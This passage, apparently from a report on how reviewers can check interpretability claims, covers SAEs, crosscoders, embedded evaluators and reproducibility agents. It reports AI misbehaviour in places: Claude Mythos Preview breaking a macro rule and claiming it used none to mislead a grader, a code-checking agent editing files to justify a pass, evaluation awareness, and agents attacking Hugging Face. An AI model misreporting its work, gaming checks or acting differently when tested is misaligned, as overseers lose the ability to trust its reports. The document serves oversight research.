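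The new SAEs may also be a weak baseline. The new SAE explained more variance than DeepMind's, but when Gupte and colleagues replaced the layer's output with each SAE's reconstruction of it, the pruned model's prediction loss rose by 0.17 with the new SAE and by 0.11 with DeepMind's. On a test of whether latents keep a city's country separate from its other attributes, DeepMind's MLP dictionary scored 0.55 and the new one 0.19.

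The two sets of SAEs also differ in their training text. Gupte and colleagues trained theirs on the Pile and say Gemma Scope was too, but DeepMind mostly used text similar to Gemma 1's training data. All the tests used the pruned model, so they don't show how much worse DeepMind's SAEs performed because of the pruning.

I would still be comfortable using an existing dictionary to look for leads in a pruned copy.

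Gupte and colleagues left quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, to future work. Reviewers often quantize a large model to fit it on their own hardware, and they should measure the reconstruction again afterward.

None of this shows that a dictionary would work on a different, larger model. A chat, fine-tuned or pruned copy starts from the original's weights, so its activations have the same length and most directions probably keep their meaning. Separately trained models don't share that starting point. Gemma 2 2B's activations contain 2,304 numbers and Qwen3-8B's contain 4,096, so an SAE for one can't accept the other's activations.

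Matching lengths wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose models A and B represent exactly the same concepts, but B's directions are rotated:

`x_B = R x_A`

Suppose model B's activations are Rx_A, where x_A is model A's activation vector and R is a rotation that the reviewer doesn't know. On model B, an SAE trained on model A would compute σ(W₁Rx_A + b₁) instead of σ(W₁x_A + b₁), so its latents would be meaningless.

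A reviewer can therefore extend a claim to a closed model, but can't reuse the dictionary behind it. For example, the claim that chat models have a direction that controls refusal gets stronger each time someone confirms it in another model family or at another size, but extending it to a closed model is still an extrapolation. A larger model may also have abilities that a smaller open model lacks, such as recognising that researchers are testing it, and researchers can't study those abilities in the smaller model.

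For Karne's result on Serbian, a suitable wording would be:

In Gemma 3 27B, latents that respond to a sentence in English and Russian often don't respond to it in Serbian. The same pattern appears in two smaller Gemma 3 models. Nobody has tested for it in the closed model under review, and the dictionaries used to find it in Gemma can't run on that model.

The last sentence matters because readers often take "language models" in a paper's title to include the one they use.

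### Reading a developer's findings about its own model

Anthropic published NLAs for open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, but its findings about Claude come from NLAs that outsiders don't have.

Some of those findings are specific and useful. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Well before the model answered, the NLA's explanations repeatedly referred to the user's supposed native language and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

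In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculator rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this.

These second checks don't rely on the NLA, but they do rely on Anthropic. An outsider can't inspect the training data or produce an attribution graph for Claude. They also can't repeat the calculator test exactly, because Anthropic redacted the system prompt.

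Outsiders can sometimes check a reported behaviour without checking the explanation for it. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number when the user asked for one, but almost always gave an even number when the system prompt contained a formula rewarding even numbers. Anthropic published that prompt, so anyone with access to the model could try it, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the behaviour brittle. The claim that the model was privately weighing the reward depends on Anthropic's NLA.

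The findings on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, are harder to check. According to Anthropic's announcement of its NLAs, the NLAs' explanations showed signs of this awareness on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, and in under 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

Anthropic took explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them suggested awareness. This rule could produce many false alarms. If each explanation had a 0.5% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, and the errors were independent, about 22% of transcripts would count as aware:

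`1 − (1 − 0.005)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22`

The low figure for real conversations makes this account unlikely, since it implies a false-alarm rate of no more than about 0.02% per explanation on ordinary text. But the rate could be higher on benchmark problems. One explanation was counted as showing awareness when it described the text only as "Consistent with swebench task format". The verbalizer is a copy of Claude, so it may itself recognise the benchmark. Recognising a format is also not the same as believing that a test is under way.

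Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also rewrote some tests to be more realistic, and the measured awareness fell as they had predicted. This supports their interpretation, but the rewriting would also have made the tests harder for the verbalizer to identify as tests. They published the prompt for their grading model, so an outsider can test the method by repeating the analysis with the released NLAs on Gemma or Llama, but this would not verify the 26% figure for Claude.

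A reviewer can reasonably give more weight to findings that are awkward for the developer. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule against using macros and then wrote in its code that it had used none. The NLA's explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader. Anthropic has little reason to invent such a finding, although it benefits from showing that its tool works. A report that the NLA found no sign of deception would deserve less weight, since it would suit the developer and the NLA could have missed deception that was there.

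Outside evaluators may not have the access to settle these questions. METR (2026), a non-profit that assesses AI models for dangerous behaviour, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR access to the model through an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving replies, and provided the model's unedited written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. With this access, an evaluator can test the model's behaviour and read its reasoning, but can't run an SAE or NLA on its activations. If a developer describes internal interpretability results to such an evaluator, the evaluator can question the results but can't rerun the analysis. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post.

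For a finding of this kind, the reviewer should name who ran the analysis and who could repeat it:

Anthropic reports that its NLA showed signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 on 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems. We did not rerun Anthropic's supporting checks because we had no access to the model's activations or the NLA.

"Interpretability shows that Claude knew it was being tested" would claim much more than this evidence allows.

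### Working inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer for weeks or months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed on 12 September 2026 to accepting them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, with "employee-like access". Such access could let evaluators test a closed model's internals themselves.

The two companies then had to agree on terms with the evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

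Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic funds the work and already had a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

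The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October is closer to the original promise. Six METR staff have desks at the company and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk researchers, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly if it considers the redactions excessive.

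OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations and narrower terms. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes each organisation's terms. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives more detail on Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers.

| Evaluator and developer | What they examine | Tools and material |
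|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Anthropic's internal tools, but not normally the model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight | Relevant code and data, training transcripts with reasoning, and queries to intermediate versions of models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
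| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Selected models, evaluations and results, with tools and computing power from OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Goodfire's own interpretability platform |

Goodfire is the only one of the five teams whose main task is interpretability using a platform that OpenAI didn't build. This makes it less dependent on OpenAI's tools, but its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some of what it learns.

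Goodfire also has commercial ties to the companies whose models it might assess. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) lists Anthropic among its investors. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which relays a report by The Information, Anthropic invested $1 million, and OpenAI later discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The talks failed, partly because Goodfire's managers saw more long-term value in selling to several developers. A reviewer who cites Goodfire's measurements should mention these ties, though they don't make the measurements wrong.

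METR's access at Anthropic is broader, but the restriction on information about model architecture matters for interpretability. To build a transcoder or an attribution graph from scratch, an evaluator needs to know how the model's layers fit together. Without that information, METR would probably have to rely on Anthropic's tools for much of this work and accept any blind spots they have. Clubic reports that Anthropic is generally willing to seek approval to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, so METR could ask for those details if a finding depended on them.

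Unlike a reader of published case studies, an evaluator with inside access can choose which transcripts to examine, even when using the developer's own tool. Suppose the evaluator draws 300 at random and the tool flags none. If the tool never misses a case, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce no cases in 300 only about 5% of the time. The limit rises to 2% if the tool detects half the cases and to 10% if it detects a tenth. The evaluator could estimate the tool's detection rate by asking the developer to plant behaviours in copies of the model and keep secret what it planted.

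Talking to staff also helps, because the people who maintain a tool often know where it fails. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. She criticises OpenAI for limiting conversations to approved staff and for not giving any assessor access to its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

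Apollo also can't publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring tool missed a certain kind of behaviour, Apollo might be unable to report it. However, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work. Apollo can also say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

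Time is another constraint. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside team investigating the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had six days on site. The team had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks are clear improvements, but checking an unfamiliar interpretability tool could take up much of that time.

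An embedded evaluator's write-up should say who chose the cases, who built the tool and what the developer withheld. With invented details, it might read:

The evaluators worked inside the company for four months. They used the company's NLA to examine 300 randomly chosen transcripts from one training run, and it flagged none. In a separate test, the NLA detected 6 of 12 planted behaviours. The evaluators could not build a second tool because the company withheld the model's architecture. The result applies to this training run and does not rule out behaviour that the NLA misses.

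## Finding a second measurement that fails differently

An evaluator whose tool detects only half of the planted behaviours will want a second tool, which helps more if it misses different problems. If two dictionaries both lack a refusal latent because their builders trained them on web text, a clean result from the second adds almost nothing to a clean result from the first.

### The arithmetic of two clean results

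Suppose each of two checks misses a hidden problem 30% of the time. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. In general:

`P(both miss) = 0.09 + 0.21ρ`

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the checks always miss the same problems. The 0.21 is 0.3 × 0.7, the variance of an event that happens 30% of the time. If ρ is 0.6, both checks miss the problem 21.6% of the time. The second check then catches only 28% of the problems that the first one missed, compared with 70% if their misses were unrelated.

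The table shows what this does to a reviewer's conclusion, assuming a 10% chance of a problem beforehand and no false alarms.

| Clean results | Chance of missing a real problem | Remaining chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 30% | 3.2% |
| Two checks, ρ = 0.6 | 21.6% | 2.3% |
| Two checks, ρ = 0 | 9% | 1.0% |

A less sensitive second check can therefore be the better choice. If it misses half of all problems but its misses are unrelated to the first check's, 15% of problems get past both, and the chance of a problem after two clean results is 1.6%. With the more sensitive but correlated check, that chance is 2.3%.

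False alarms work the same way. If two tools each wrongly flag 10% of healthy models, both will flag 1% of healthy models when their errors are unrelated, and 6.4% when their errors have a correlation of 0.6.

A third check makes it harder to calculate how often all the checks fail together. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof by Chen that the correlations between pairs don't determine this rate. If three checks each miss 30% of problems and no two checks' misses are correlated, the chance that all three miss a problem could be anything from 0% to 9%. At 9%, the third check misses every problem that the other two both miss, so it adds nothing when both of them have come back clean.

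### Estimating the correlation

Nobody seems to have published ρ for a pair of interpretability tools. The closest measurements come from research on language models as judges, which grade or label text in place of people. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

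`effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2`

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. With independent errors, this should have happened less than once.

Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two kinds of judge. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was shared training, an overly literal reading of the instructions, or disagreement among the people who supplied the correct answers.

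These results apply directly to feature labels, since language models write and score them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge tends to mark a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. This inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own provider. A Gemini model that scores labels written by another Gemini model might score them too high for the same reason. The results are only an analogy for dictionaries and probes, but they are a good reason not to assume that ρ is zero.

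A reviewer can estimate the correlation between the two tools' misses by running both on the same set of models with planted behaviours. Suppose each tool misses the behaviour in 12 of 40 models, and 8 of those models are the same for both. The tools then miss a behaviour together 20% of the time, and ρ is (0.20 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.52. With 40 models, the true rate of joint misses could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 35%, but even a rough estimate would show whether two tools are close to duplicates.

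Two tools' misses will be somewhat correlated even if the tools have nothing in common, because some problems are harder to find than others. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and each tool misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, with no other connection between their misses. Each tool then misses 30% of all problems, and both miss the same 13%, which gives a correlation of 0.19. Reviewers should therefore treat the 1.0% in the table as a best case.

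The set-up around the tools can also raise the correlation. AuditBench tested every tool on the same 56 models, which is the right design for this measurement, but it also had the same Claude agent use every tool. If the agent ignores a certain kind of clue, all the tools will seem to miss the same behaviours. Having different investigators use the two tools would be better.

### What the second measurement shares with the first

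A reviewer who has no estimate of ρ can at least list what the two measurements have in common. The table does this for a first result from a released SAE, ordering the possible second measurements from most to least in common with the first.

| Second measurement | What it shares with the SAE result | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| An SAE trained with another seed | Builder, training text, objective and settings | An accident of one training run |
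| Another width or sparsity from the same builder | Builder, training text and most of the objective | A result that depends on one setting |
| An SAE from a different builder | Usually the aim of rebuilding activations from few latents, and often similar web text | The effects of one builder's text, filtering and training recipe |
| A supervised probe | The model's activations, and often the reviewer's examples | Information that the SAE lost or scattered |
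| A behavioural test | The model, and the reviewer's idea of the problem | A claim about the model's internals that predicts the wrong behaviour |

This order is only a guide to independence, and the last row isn't the best check for every purpose. A behavioural test shares little with an SAE, but it will miss a behaviour that the model conceals during testing. It works best when the claim about the internals implies a specific prediction. For example, if a latent seems to make a model defer to users who say they are doctors, the reviewer can ask the same questions with and without that statement and compare how often the model defers.

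Two measurements can easily share examples by accident. DeepMind's data on harmful intent had a flaw involving question marks, which could have led an SAE latent and a probe to agree for the same bad reason. The second measurement should therefore use new examples from another source.

A second dictionary for the same model from a different builder is often hard to get, because Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope cover different model families. Researchers usually have to find a community dictionary, which may have been trained on a different version of the model. *Qwen-Scope* lists the base version for every model except Qwen3.5-27B, so comparing one of its Qwen3 dictionaries with a community dictionary for a Qwen3 chat model would change the model as well as the builder.

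A reviewer could instead repeat the study on Llama with Llama Scope. If the result holds, it is good evidence for a general claim about language models. If it fails, the reviewer can't tell whether the failure comes from the model or the dictionary.

### The same kind of latent from different builders

A July 2026 comparison, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ran into this difficulty. It studied latents that are active on a single word and its variants, because these are easy to match across dictionaries. The researchers removed one latent at a time and compared the drop in the model's score for that word with the drop from removing other latents of similar strength. They also recorded how often the word "recovered", meaning its rank among the possible next words stayed within about twice its original value.

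| Model | Dictionary | Layers with a significant fall | Latents whose word recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Google DeepMind | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Community | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Google DeepMind | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Community | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 98% |

The abstract contrasts Llama Scope with the other dictionaries "on the same base model", but the tables list Llama Scope only for Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model. Its high recovery rate could therefore come from the model, the dictionary or both. The Gemma rows are the useful ones for comparing dictionary builders.

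The two builders' dictionaries lead to nearly the same conclusion for Gemma 2 2B, but not for Gemma 3 1B. For the latter, a reviewer with only DeepMind's dictionary would conclude that these latents matter in about a third of the layers, while one with only the community dictionary would conclude that they matter in nearly three quarters. In the last quarter of the layers, removing a latent also had about five times as much effect with the community dictionary. The comparison doesn't show which dictionary is closer to the truth, but it does show that the number of layers where these latents matter depends on the dictionary as well as the model.

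To find the cause, the researchers compared 627 matched words across the two Gemma models and found that the community latents had larger effects than DeepMind's. The two builders use different rules to decide which latents are active, so the researchers then compared SAEs that differed only in this rule. This time the difference was in the opposite direction, which leaves the training text, the number of latents and other details of the training recipe as possible explanations. The researchers advise repeating removal tests whenever switching to another family of SAEs.

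### How a training penalty created false differences between models

Research on crosscoders shows how an error can survive an independent replication. A crosscoder is a feature dictionary trained on two models at once, so that researchers can see what changed between them. Anthropic introduced this use in 2024. For a base model and its chat version, each latent has one strength, f, but two directions:

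`base reconstruction = f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + … + constant`

`chat reconstruction = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + constant`

If a latent's base direction has almost no length, the latent contributes nothing to rebuilding the base model's activations. Anthropic's researchers took such latents to be concepts that existed only in the chat model. If they were right, these latents would give a safety reviewer a very useful list of everything that chat training had added.

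The latents in Anthropic's crosscoder fell into three clear groups: shared, base-only and chat-only. Kissane and colleagues then used their own code to train a crosscoder on a different model, Gemma 2 2B, and found the same three groups. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reports that Anthropic's core results "replicate".

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of the chat-only latents were not specific to the chat model. The cause was a penalty that both groups had used to keep the number of active latents low. For each latent, it is proportional to:

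`f × (‖b‖ + ‖c‖)`

This creates two problems. The first, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage, happens when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. Suppose its direction should have length 1.0 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and the penalty shortens each by 0.4. The crosscoder then learns lengths of 0.6 and 0, so the concept appears to be missing from the base model.

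The second problem, latent decoupling, can occur even when the concept is equally strong in both models. If a concept has strength 3 and a direction of length 1 in each model, one shared latent adds 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 to the sparsity penalty. A chat-only latent and a separate base-only latent add 3 each, for the same total. Because the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent, the crosscoder may present one concept as two unrelated ones.

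To test for these problems, Minder and colleagues returned to the base model's activations. For each supposedly chat-only latent, they found the multiplier β that made its chat direction fit those activations best:

`choose β to minimise the sum of ‖β f c − h‖² over many tokens`

Here h is the base model's activation. The researchers repeated the calculation with the chat model's activations and divided the base multiplier by the chat multiplier. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. They found shrinkage when they repeated the calculation on what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and decoupling when they repeated it on what the crosscoder did reconstruct.

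A crosscoder trained with the original penalty on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B had 3,176 chat-only latents, and most of them failed the test. The crosscoder from Kissane and colleagues' replication showed similar effects.

The test was a useful second measurement, though the ranking above might place it low because it used the same latents as the original method. It compared those latents directly with the base model's activations and didn't use the lengths that the penalty had distorted. A reviewer who suspects a particular assumption should look for a measurement that doesn't rely on it, even if the rest of the method stays the same.

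Minder and colleagues then trained a new crosscoder with BatchTopK, the rule the community SAEs also use. It has no penalty on length and keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents across a batch of text, here an average of 100 per token. Representing one concept with two latents uses two of those places instead of one, which discourages decoupling. Almost all of the new crosscoder's chat-only latents passed the test. They included several related to refusals and one that is active when the user states something false.

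A separate experiment supported the correction. The researchers added sets of latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. Among the new crosscoder's top latents, the half whose lengths were most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap between the models at the start of replies, and the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the lengths didn't identify the more important latents.

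Ordinary quality scores would not have exposed the problem. With all the latents included, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap at the start of replies and 59% over whole replies. They captured the difference between the models equally well, and only the sorting of latents into shared and chat-only was wrong.

BatchTopK may introduce an error in the opposite direction. A shared latent that reduces reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so BatchTopK will select it over a chat-only latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. It could therefore leave out a new and important concept. Minder and colleagues tried a version without this bias, but it brought back more decoupling. Much of the difference between the models was also missing from both crosscoders' reconstructions. The main experiments used the middle layer of a small model, though the researchers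 saw similar effects in Llama 3 models and in models fine-tuned for reasoning and medicine.

The researchers were independent of Anthropic but not of every developer. Julian Minder and Clément Dumas were at universities in Switzerland and France and did the work through MATS. They had started by replicating Anthropic's post during Neel Nanda's training phase there, according to MATS's *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024). Nanda, who supervised the paper, works at Google DeepMind and co-wrote Gemma Scope, and the main experiments used Google's Gemma. So the outsiders found and corrected the flaw in Anthropic's method with help from a researcher at another developer. That doesn't make the result less convincing, especially since Minder and colleagues released their code and models.

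### What rerunning the code can establish

Rerunning a study's code is often the first check reviewers think of. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested what this check can catch. They built an AI agent that reads an interpretability study, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results and checks whether the findings extend to new data or models. They applied it to 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people.

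More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. Many were mundane, such as missing packages or code that expected a differently shaped list of numbers. Others affected the results. One AI-written study reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that its code had used only the first 20 examples, which is why the rerun gave 0.72. Another claimed strong support for a proposed circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In one human-written project, the code for two of the paper's experiments was missing.

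Human experts found 87 failures in the 30 projects. The agent found 67 of them and another 51 that the experts missed. The experts spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project, while the agent usually needed less than 30 minutes for an AI-written project and about an hour for a human-written one. When the researchers stopped the agent from running code, its agreement with the experts fell from above 80% to about 45% on average.

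These are good reasons to rerun code, but the evidence has limits. The three experts were co-authors of the paper, and only one of them reviewed each project. The agent runs on Anthropic's Claude Code, and in early tests it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass. Bai and colleagues responded with stricter instructions and file restrictions. They also ran each evaluation three times and passed an item only if it passed every time, which guards against random slips but not against a mistake that Claude makes consistently. They suggest combining different models in future, but the research on judges suggests that this would help less than the number of models implies.

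Rerunning a study's code can establish that the published numbers follow from the published code and files, but not that the files are sound. If someone had rerun the code from the crosscoder replication, they would have loaded the same crosscoder and found the same three groups of latents. Any error in the crosscoder itself would have affected both results in the same way.

The agent's tests on new models go further because they can change the dictionary too. They were also the hardest part to do well. The agent sometimes checked only whether early layers played a similar role in another model, and the experts considered this check too shallow.

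### Which claims need another toolchain

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey written mainly by university researchers, proposes judging interpretability results on five dimensions. A reviewer can use these dimensions to decide where a different toolchain, meaning a different dictionary with its own software and labels, is worth the effort.

An attribution method is faithful if its importance scores match the effects of real interventions, which a reviewer can determine using the original model. If an attribution graph ranks ten latents by importance, the reviewer changes each one in the original model, ranks them by the size of the effect, and compares the two rankings. A second dictionary isn't essential, because the claim is only that the method measures its own latents correctly.

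Completeness is how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, and a second toolchain matters a great deal for assessing it. The survey's measures include the share of variance that a dictionary leaves unexplained, which shows how large the gap is but not what it contains. An unexplained 10% could be noise, or it could include the computation that makes the model refuse. A probe can test for a property the reviewer already has in mind, and another builder's dictionary might reveal one they hadn't thought of.

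A result is stable if it survives changes that shouldn't matter. The survey's tests vary the random seed, the settings and the wording of the input, all of which a reviewer can change within one toolchain. A crosscoder with the original penalty could probably pass every seed test and still produce false chat-only latents, because every run would use the same penalty. The reviewer should therefore also test whether the result survives a change of builder or objective.

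Causal validity asks whether the identified parts are necessary for the behaviour, sufficient for it and specific to it. The survey defines necessity as the share of performance lost when those parts are removed:

`necessity = 1 − (performance after removal / original performance)`

Suppose a model scores 80% on a task. Removing the latents for a concept from one dictionary lowers the score to 60%, for a necessity of 25%, and removing the matching latents from another lowers it to 30%, for a necessity of 62.5%. Both interventions change the model's behavior, but each figure depends on the dictionary as well as the model. One dictionary is enough for a claim about a latent it contains, but a claim that the model depends on the concept also needs the second dictionary or a direction found with a probe.

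Human interpretability is about whether explanations help people predict or correct a model's behaviour. The reviewer has to test this with people who haven't seen the original labels, because another toolchain can't measure it. The test has to compare their predictions with those of people who had no explanation.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that testing all five dimensions may take too many resources for large studies. They also ask researchers to compare every method with baselines such as random directions, single neurons and, where labels exist, supervised probes. A study that follows their protocol will already include a measurement that doesn't depend on the dictionary. The reviewer should check that the probe and the dictionary were tested on the same new examples, and look closely at the cases where their results differ.

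## Reducing dependence and what it costs

A second measurement can catch an error in a developer's tool, but it doesn't necessarily give the researcher a replacement. To depend less on the developer, a researcher has to replace a component in the inventory or find a way to afford a replacement. Each of the main remedies helps with only some of the components in the inventory.

| Remedy | Rows it changes | Main cost | What it leaves in place |
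|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small dictionary | Dictionary, its training data, settings | About 12 hours on one A100 for one layer | The model, and usually the training objective |
| Study a model with published training data | Model, and possibly the dictionary's training data | The model may be less like the one under review | The need for a dictionary, labels and software |
| Use public computing | Hosting, and what the researcher can afford in other rows | Free to eligible users, paid for by the public | Developers' decisions about which models to release |
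| Get fuller documentation | None, but more faults become visible | The builder's staff time | Every component |
| Move the tool to a new maintainer | Software | Salaries | Existing test cases and scoring rules |

### Training a small dictionary

Many outside researchers could afford to train an SAE on one layer of a model, though few could afford a suite like Gemma Scope. If a high-end processor rents for $3 an hour, an SAE like those Korznikov and colleagues trained would cost about $36. At the same rate, and based on Ameisen and colleagues' estimates of training time, a cross-layer transcoder would cost $630 for Gemma 2 2B and about $11,500 for Gemma 2 9B. These figures leave out failed runs and staff time.

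Storage need not be a problem either if the researcher reuses activations, as Koriagin and colleagues did. At two bytes per number, 20 million activations from Gemma 2 2B take about 92 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Saving a different activation for each of 1.28 billion training tokens would take about 5.9 terabytes.

The main advantage is that the researcher chooses the text. Suppose a concept appears once in 10 million tokens of web text but once in 10,000 tokens of agent transcripts. A set of 20 million activations from web text would contain about two examples. If half the set came from transcripts, there would be about 1,000.

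The new dictionary would still have the weaknesses of the training objective, and it would also reflect the researcher's expectations. A researcher who trains it on text full of deception will probably get a latent for deception. That latent is useful for locating the concept but is poor evidence that the model often uses it.

Some questions can be answered without a dictionary. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt built Murano, a framework that joins existing interpretability libraries into one workflow. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) used it in *MURANO* to repeat an experiment on how Meta's LLaMA-2-13B represents truth. They found a direction for truth the way researchers find the refusal direction, by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Adding this direction to the model's activations on false statements closed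 88% of the gap between its scores for "TRUE" and "FALSE", compared with 85% in the original study. Subtracting it on true statements closed 98%, compared with 97%. The experiment requires labelled statements and access to the model's internals, but no latents or feature labels.

Bayat Makou and colleagues, however, loaded a Gemma Scope dictionary through SAELens to demonstrate steering with an SAE. They had replaced some of the software but still relied on DeepMind for the dictionary.

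### Using models with published training data

EleutherAI's Pythia models and Ai2's OLMo models come with their training data. According to *Navigating the open source AI landscape*, EleutherAI co-founder Connor Leahy argued in 2021 that safety researchers needed models' parameters, and in 2022 the group released GPT-NeoX-20B, trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte dataset. EleutherAI later trained Pythia on the Pile too.

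A researcher who has a model's training data can count how often a concept appears in it and judge whether a dictionary had a reasonable chance of learning that concept. They can also train the dictionary on the same text as the model, which outsiders can't do for Gemma or Qwen. And they can search the data, as the successful teams in Anthropic's 2025 auditing contest could.

The drawback of switching to models with published training data is mainly that the findings are less relevant to the model under review. Pythia models have had no chat training, so they are of little use for studying refusals. OLMo has chat versions, but a finding about OLMo does not establish the same claim about Gemma. Published data is most useful for testing a method, because the researcher can look up what the model was trained on, and less useful for reviewing a particular commercial model.

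### Sharing public computing

The largest open-weight models are too big for most university groups to run. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Meta's Llama-3.1-405B take up 810 gigabytes, so they don't fit on ten processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs such models on shared machines, so researchers can read or change their activations remotely. The US National Science Foundation gave $9 million to launch it, according to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*.

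According to Granted AI, a website that lists research grants, users with an educational affiliation pay nothing but must accept a service agreement and briefly describe their plans. Graduate students need a faculty member's support. The listing describes the free access as intended for US researchers and educators, which would exclude many independent contributors to interpretability research.

NDIF also depends on expensive hardware. NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI* describes further funding for two supercomputers at the University of Illinois centre that is helping to establish NDIF. Volodymyr Kindratenko, a director at the centre, says DeltaAI will let researchers routinely use models with hundreds of billions of parameters, which most academics can't do.

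This removes a barrier to running large models, but researchers still depend on developers to release them. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* gives examples that include Llama-3.1-405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and EleutherAI's GPT-J. Access to a model's activations doesn't include a dictionary for them, so NDIF helps most with probes and interventions, which need little or no training.

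The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), another US programme, may be a better source of computing power for training dictionaries. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* reports a $35 million award and says a three-page request can be enough for a start-up allocation. One Nvidia contribution provides at least four DGX machines for a month or more. At the usual eight processors per machine, four machines would supply about 23,000 processor-hours in 30 days. If the processors are comparable to H100s, that is roughly six times what Ameisen and colleagues estimate is needed to train a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B. Researchers still have to win the allocation and know how to use it.

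### Asking the builder for fuller documentation

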